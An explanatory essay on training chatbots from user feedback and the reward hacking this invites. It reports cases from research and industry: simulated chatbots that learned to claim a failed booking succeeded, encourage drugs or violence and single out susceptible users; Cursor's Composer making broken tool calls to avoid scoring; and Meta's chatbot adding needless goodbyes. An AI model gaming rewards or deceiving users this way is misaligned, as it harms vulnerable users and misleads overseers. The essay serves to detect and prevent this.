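Under these rules a company may withhold a model that most users prefer. One could object that adults can decide for themselves what kind of chatbot is good for them. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment had tried all three styles. Feeling understood is also a real benefit, and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users felt they had lost a friend.

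The objection is persuasive about tone but much less so about accuracy. When people vote, they can see whether an answer is warm or formal and know which they like, but they often can't see that it contains a mistake. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect from AI. Someone who wants the truth but votes for a flattering falsehood hasn't agreed to give up the truth, so rejecting the model that gave that answer may respect the person's wishes better than releasing it.

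It also seems possible for a model to be warm without causing this harm. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the answer sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, while affirming their actions did. A company can therefore let users choose a friendly personality and still require the model to tell them when they are wrong, whichever personality they choose. OpenAI announced a choice of personalities after the rollback.

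Users' choices also affect other people. If a chatbot talks a user out of an apology they owe, the person owed it loses out too. But a company shouldn't treat every small or uncertain harm as a reason to overrule users' preferences. A drop of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, from one exploratory result, is a reason to investigate and to tell users, but probably not to take away a chatbot they like.

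If a model meets the limits and people still prefer it later, the company should accept their choice, even if its staff find the model annoying. When the company has to withdraw a popular model, it can at least do so gradually. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people should have several months to move to another model, unless keeping the old one risks catastrophic harm.

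## Training on user feedback without reinforcing its errors

A company can use feedback to train its next model as well as to choose which model to release. Doing this repeatedly creates a loop:

1. The current model determines which answers users see.
2. Users react to those answers.
3. The company trains a reward model on the reactions and uses it to train a new chatbot.
4. The new chatbot replaces the old one, and users react to its answers.

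An error in one round of training can grow in the next. Suppose satisfied users often add a heart to the last message of a conversation, which usually says goodbye. The reward model learns to score goodbyes highly, so the next chatbot says goodbye more often. Users never asked for the extra goodbyes, but even more of the messages they heart in the next round contain one.

### How popular search results stay popular

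Search engines have a similar loop, which *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) calls entrenchment. A search engine that ranks pages by popularity puts popular pages at the top, where they get more visits and become more popular still. The paper models a page's popularity as the share of users who have visited it multiplied by how much an average user would like it.

Suppose a new page has a quality of 0.9, but only 1% of users have visited it. Its popularity is 0.009. An older page with a quality of 0.4 that half of users have visited has a popularity of 0.2, so it ranks higher even though it is much worse. Pandey and colleagues cite an estimate that a good page could take more than 60 times as long to become widely known when a search engine ranks pages by popularity as when people find pages only by browsing.

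They propose showing some unvisited pages at random. The best results stay at the top, and each place below them has a fixed chance, say one in ten, of going to a random page that users haven't visited. With more randomness, the search engine finds good new pages sooner but also shows users more bad ones.

Pandey and colleagues tested a simpler version on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw items strictly in order of popularity, while the other saw new items just below 20th place. The share of votes that rated an item funny was about 60% higher in the second group. Because their place was fixed, the test supports giving new items exposure but doesn't show how well the coin tosses work.

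A recent video recommender seems to have the same problem. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with 400 million daily users. Compared with the previous system, when the new one handled all requests in a test group, likes rose by 15% on the main app and 13% on a lighter version, but views of videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The two systems differed in several ways, so training on user reactions may not have caused the fall, but a company that looked only at likes would have missed it.

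### A language model can write whatever earns the reaction

A ranker can only promote pages that exist, while a language model trained on reactions can write new text to earn them.

*Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the follow-up questions that an Alibaba shopping assistant writes for users to click. A suggestion can attract clicks even if the assistant can't answer it or the product feature it mentions doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues therefore scored suggestions on whether the assistant could answer them, whether they were accurate, and whether they added something useful. They multiplied the three scores, so a zero for accuracy made the total zero. Their final system increased orders by 8.47%, but the baseline was another version trained by reinforcement learning, apparently on the same quality scores. The test therefore doesn't show how much better these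 scores are than clicks.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a reward model can fit users' choices well and still be a bad target. Training moves the chatbot towards answers with high predicted scores, and some of those scores are high only because the prediction is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the problem gets worse as the chatbot moves further from the answers the reward model learned from.

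A small calculation shows how quickly a rare error can spread. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always gets the top score. For each prompt, the company generates four answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the chatbot to write like the answers it kept. If the chatbot copies them perfectly, the trick spreads like this:

| Rounds of training | Answers containing the trick |
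|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 22.6% |
| 5 | 64.1% |
| 6 | 98.3% |

In this example, the reward model made the same rare mistake throughout and didn't get any worse, but each round selected for that mistake. Real training is slower and messier.

### An early warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how harmful such training could be. They started with a small chatbot that its maker had trained to be safe. It talked to users simulated by other language models, and training made the answers that got a thumbs-up more likely.

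In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to react badly if the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had worked. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the chatbot learned to give it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

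The chatbot also learned to treat users differently. Even when only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, it identified them from clues in the conversation and gave the rest normal advice. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 20% of them and 60% of the others, or 592 people. Harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 80% of susceptible users and 10% of the others, or 114 people. A chatbot that gives each group the response it prefers gets 604. Training favours this chatbot because its total is 2% higher than with good advice for everyone, even though the whole increase comes from harming the 20 susceptible users.

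Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored no worse than the original.

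The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had told them what to reward. The experiments therefore show which behaviors training can find if some users reward them, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which training on real people's feedback taught models to mislead them about factual and coding questions.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

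The first detailed results from a real product were milder. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, the model's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

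Han and colleagues then trained three new versions with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The first two rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts varied. At least a million user prompts went to each version:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per message | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
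| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, not from users. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also ended conversations for no reason. It answered one user's hello with a farewell, and at the highest weight it kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

This happened because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so nothing penalised a needless goodbye on the prompts used for hearts.

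Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, because the lower-weight version didn't repeat its goodbyes. But the lower-weight version already had 62% of the highest-weight version's extra goodbyes and only about a third of its extra hearts. Its increase in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 18.7%. That range assumes every prompt is independent, although some users add hearts much more often than others. If each user sent five prompts and the correlation between reactions from the same user was only 0.05, the increase would no longer be statistically significant.

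The extra goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If goodbyes kept attracting twice as many hearts as other messages, the extra ones would account for about 7% of the rise. Most of the rest probably came from the cheerful tone. That may be an improvement for someone who wants company, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the rise in hearts is weak evidence that the chatbot became more useful.

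Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. Han and colleagues controlled for some differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day, but people who already like the product may be more likely both to add hearts and to come back.

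Even if hearts caused people to return, the effect here would be tiny. A 28% rise from 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points. If the retention figure is based on hearts per message, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

### The training cycle that went wrong at version 12

Meta's AI characters went through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch. After each release, Nie and colleagues collected recent conversations and limited each character to 3% of the sample so a few popular characters wouldn't dominate. Annotators compared answers, and the team trained new reward models on their choices. Chatbots then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team kept the best if it scored above a threshold. The team used these answers and reinforcement learning to train the next version, then gave that version to some users for a week.

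Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12. On user traffic, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which suggested it would be a great success, but on conversations from internal testing the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement depth, which measures how much active users use the characters, fell by 2.9%, and the regularity of use barely changed.

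Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now try to keep the reward model's win rate below 65% and ideally near 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. But one failure is weak evidence for an exact limit, and the gap between the two win rates may have been the better warning. The researchers also decided against using user signals as direct rewards, partly because of this failure and partly because the signals are biased.

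### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a much faster loop that Cursor was using by March 2026 to train Composer, its programming model. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and runs it through a set of tests. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The process takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in one day.

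In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These changes are more convincing than a rise in hearts because they reflect what programmers did while working on their own tasks. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Cursor also found two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. A task with a 20% chance of success scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0, so Composer does better by breaking the call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

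In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Treating every question as a failure would have been a mistake, because some requests are unclear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward until the rate of edits was stable.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

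Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will object, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* similarly says that user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking because it reflects real preferences.

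Simulated training has problems too. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, and reports that artificial tasks on this scale can cause unexpected reward hacking. But Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in several of these cases the reward didn't.

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users added hearts to farewells. The reward could not measure the annoyance of users whose conversations ended too soon. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading answers and counting words. Users in OpenAI's A/B test also liked the flattering version of GPT-4o that the company later withdrew.

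Cursor's broken tool calls probably annoyed programmers, but their reactions never reached the training data because the company had discarded those examples. The clarifying questions were even less likely to cause complaints, since each one could have seemed reasonable. A drop in edits across many conversations revealed the problem.

Version 12 of Meta's AI characters is the best case for the argument, because real users did expose its failure. The reward model gave the version a high score, but an A/B test that measured engagement separately from the reward showed that people used the characters less.

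Real users are therefore likely to expose a hack only if they notice it soon enough, they dislike it, and the company counts their reaction. Programming is a favourable case because broken code often fails quickly. A customer may give a chatbot a thumbs-up and discover only at the airport that its answer about a booking was false. Even a programmer may keep an edit for months before finding a security hole in it.

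Neither Meta nor Cursor reports a chatbot targeting susceptible people, the most serious result from the simulations. That is only mildly reassuring, because both companies mostly report averages, and targeting raised the average by just 2% in the earlier example.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

A reward model can go out of date within a month or so. Nie and colleagues tested theirs on annotators' choices from live chats with the AI characters. The figures show how often each reward model agreed with the annotators, where guessing would give 50%:

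| Newest data used in training | September 2024 choices | October choices | November choices | December choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September reward model was no better than guessing on the next month's choices. Adding new data fixed this without making the model worse on older choices, so a company doesn't have to throw the old data away. Nie and colleagues kept their instructions to annotators nearly constant, which probably helped.

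The prompts used in training should be recent too. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth in an A/B test. At Kuaishou, a new recommendation system reduced comments on the main app by 5%, but increased them by 6.4% when its training data included reactions to its own recommendations. The amount of training data was about the same in both cases.

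The freshest data are on-policy, meaning they come from the same version that the company is training. Cursor uses such short cycles to keep its data on-policy. A company can also refresh the reward model during training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) does this at fixed intervals, for example every few hundred steps, by collecting new judgements on the latest version's answers. The method worked well with different intervals, but the judgements came from another language model, which can grade answers far faster than users can.

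### Showing some answers at random

Fresh data can't correct every error, because they come from answers that the current model already favours. If nearly every answer is cheerful, a company can't tell from users' reactions whether they would like a calmer one better. As in search, it can help to give a small, random share of conversations a different kind of answer and record which users got it.

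Meta could test whether goodbyes attract hearts by removing the goodbye from a random half of the answers that end with one, before users see them. Suppose 0.2% of the answers with a goodbye get a heart, compared with 0.1% of those without. Detecting that difference at 5% significance and 80% power would take about 47,000 answers. At the baseline goodbye rate of 0.72%, Meta would need about 6.5 million ordinary answers to find that many.

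If removing the goodbye makes no difference to the number of hearts, goodbyes were just common in conversations that had already gone well, and training on the randomised data will correct the reward model. If the number falls, users really do reward goodbyes. More randomness won't fix that, so the company has to give hearts less influence. It should also randomise only things that are safe to vary, so a chatbot shouldn't omit a medical warning at random.

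### Keeping one measure out of training

Han and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.95 on chatbots that the company hadn't trained to earn hearts. Once the company trains on that score, it needs a separate measure to check the result, just as it would after training on a sycophancy score.

The measure used to evaluate the model should also come from a different source than the feedback used to train it. Nie and colleagues train with a reward model that scores one answer at a time, and also evaluate with one that reads two answers together. The second may catch some errors that the first misses, but both were trained on annotators' choices, so both can repeat the annotators' mistakes. For a model that writes code, a more independent check would be whether the code still works a month later.

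The company can also gradually make this measure less reliable by using it to choose among many versions. A new version every five hours means up to 33 a week. If all 33 are equally good and the company keeps the one that scores highest, luck will make the winner's score about two standard errors too high. Testing the winner again on new data would remove this error.

Short cycles also leave no time for slow tests of every version. A company in Cursor's position could save one version each week and compare it with the version from a month earlier, using measures that take time to collect, such as later bug reports.

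### Limiting how far each round can go

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting version, and if training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 0.72% of answers contain a goodbye and the reward model wrongly scores those answers 0.2 points higher than all others. Training then raises the share of answers with a goodbye to 5.1% if β is 0.1, but only to 1.9% if β is 0.2. A stronger penalty limits the damage from the error, but it also limits improvements that users would like.

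Meta's 65% ceiling on the reward model's win rate has a similar purpose, but it applies to one version at a time, so small changes can still accumulate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if three successive versions each beat the previous one 60% of the time, the last would beat the original 77% of the time. Besides keeping an older model for comparison, the company should therefore collect new judgements before the reward model has to score very different answers.

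Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that uses hearts only to choose among answers that are already helpful enough. Suppose a needless farewell scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for hearts, while a useful reply scores 0.8 and 0.2. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts 0.3, the farewell wins by 0.65 to 0.62. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 0.7 would exclude the farewell regardless of its score for hearts. They haven't tested this rule, and a chatbot could still exploit errors in the helpfulness score.

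### Watching behaviour that the reward ignores

Simple counts can reveal problems that the reward doesn't measure. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code. At Meta, the number of goodbyes and follow-up questions showed that the chatbot was ending conversations. Nie and colleagues check whether training favours answers that are longer or contain more emojis, stock phrases and similar features.

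Removing a feature from the reward may not stop a chatbot from using it more. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them directly. The chatbot's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers think the chatbot copied emojis from earlier messages, some of them written by its previous versions. They now also clean the training conversations, and software that removes repetitive phrases cut those phrases by 60% in live chats.

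The choice of training prompts also needs care. Nie and colleagues tried to find difficult prompts by selecting those with low average scores. This picked four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations tend to score lower whatever their quality. Variation in scores across several answers to a prompt was a better guide to its difficulty.

A company should also track the share of examples it discards from training. If that share suddenly rises, the model may have learned to avoid being scored, as Composer did by making broken tool calls.

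Harm to a small group is the hardest to find, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. Reviewers could find it more efficiently by having the old and new models answer the same prompts, then reading the conversations where the predicted reward rose most. In the earlier example with 20 susceptible users, all of the gain came from them, so their conversations should show some of the largest increases. The reviewers should be people, because the language model judges in Williams and colleagues' experiments often missed the subtler manipulation.
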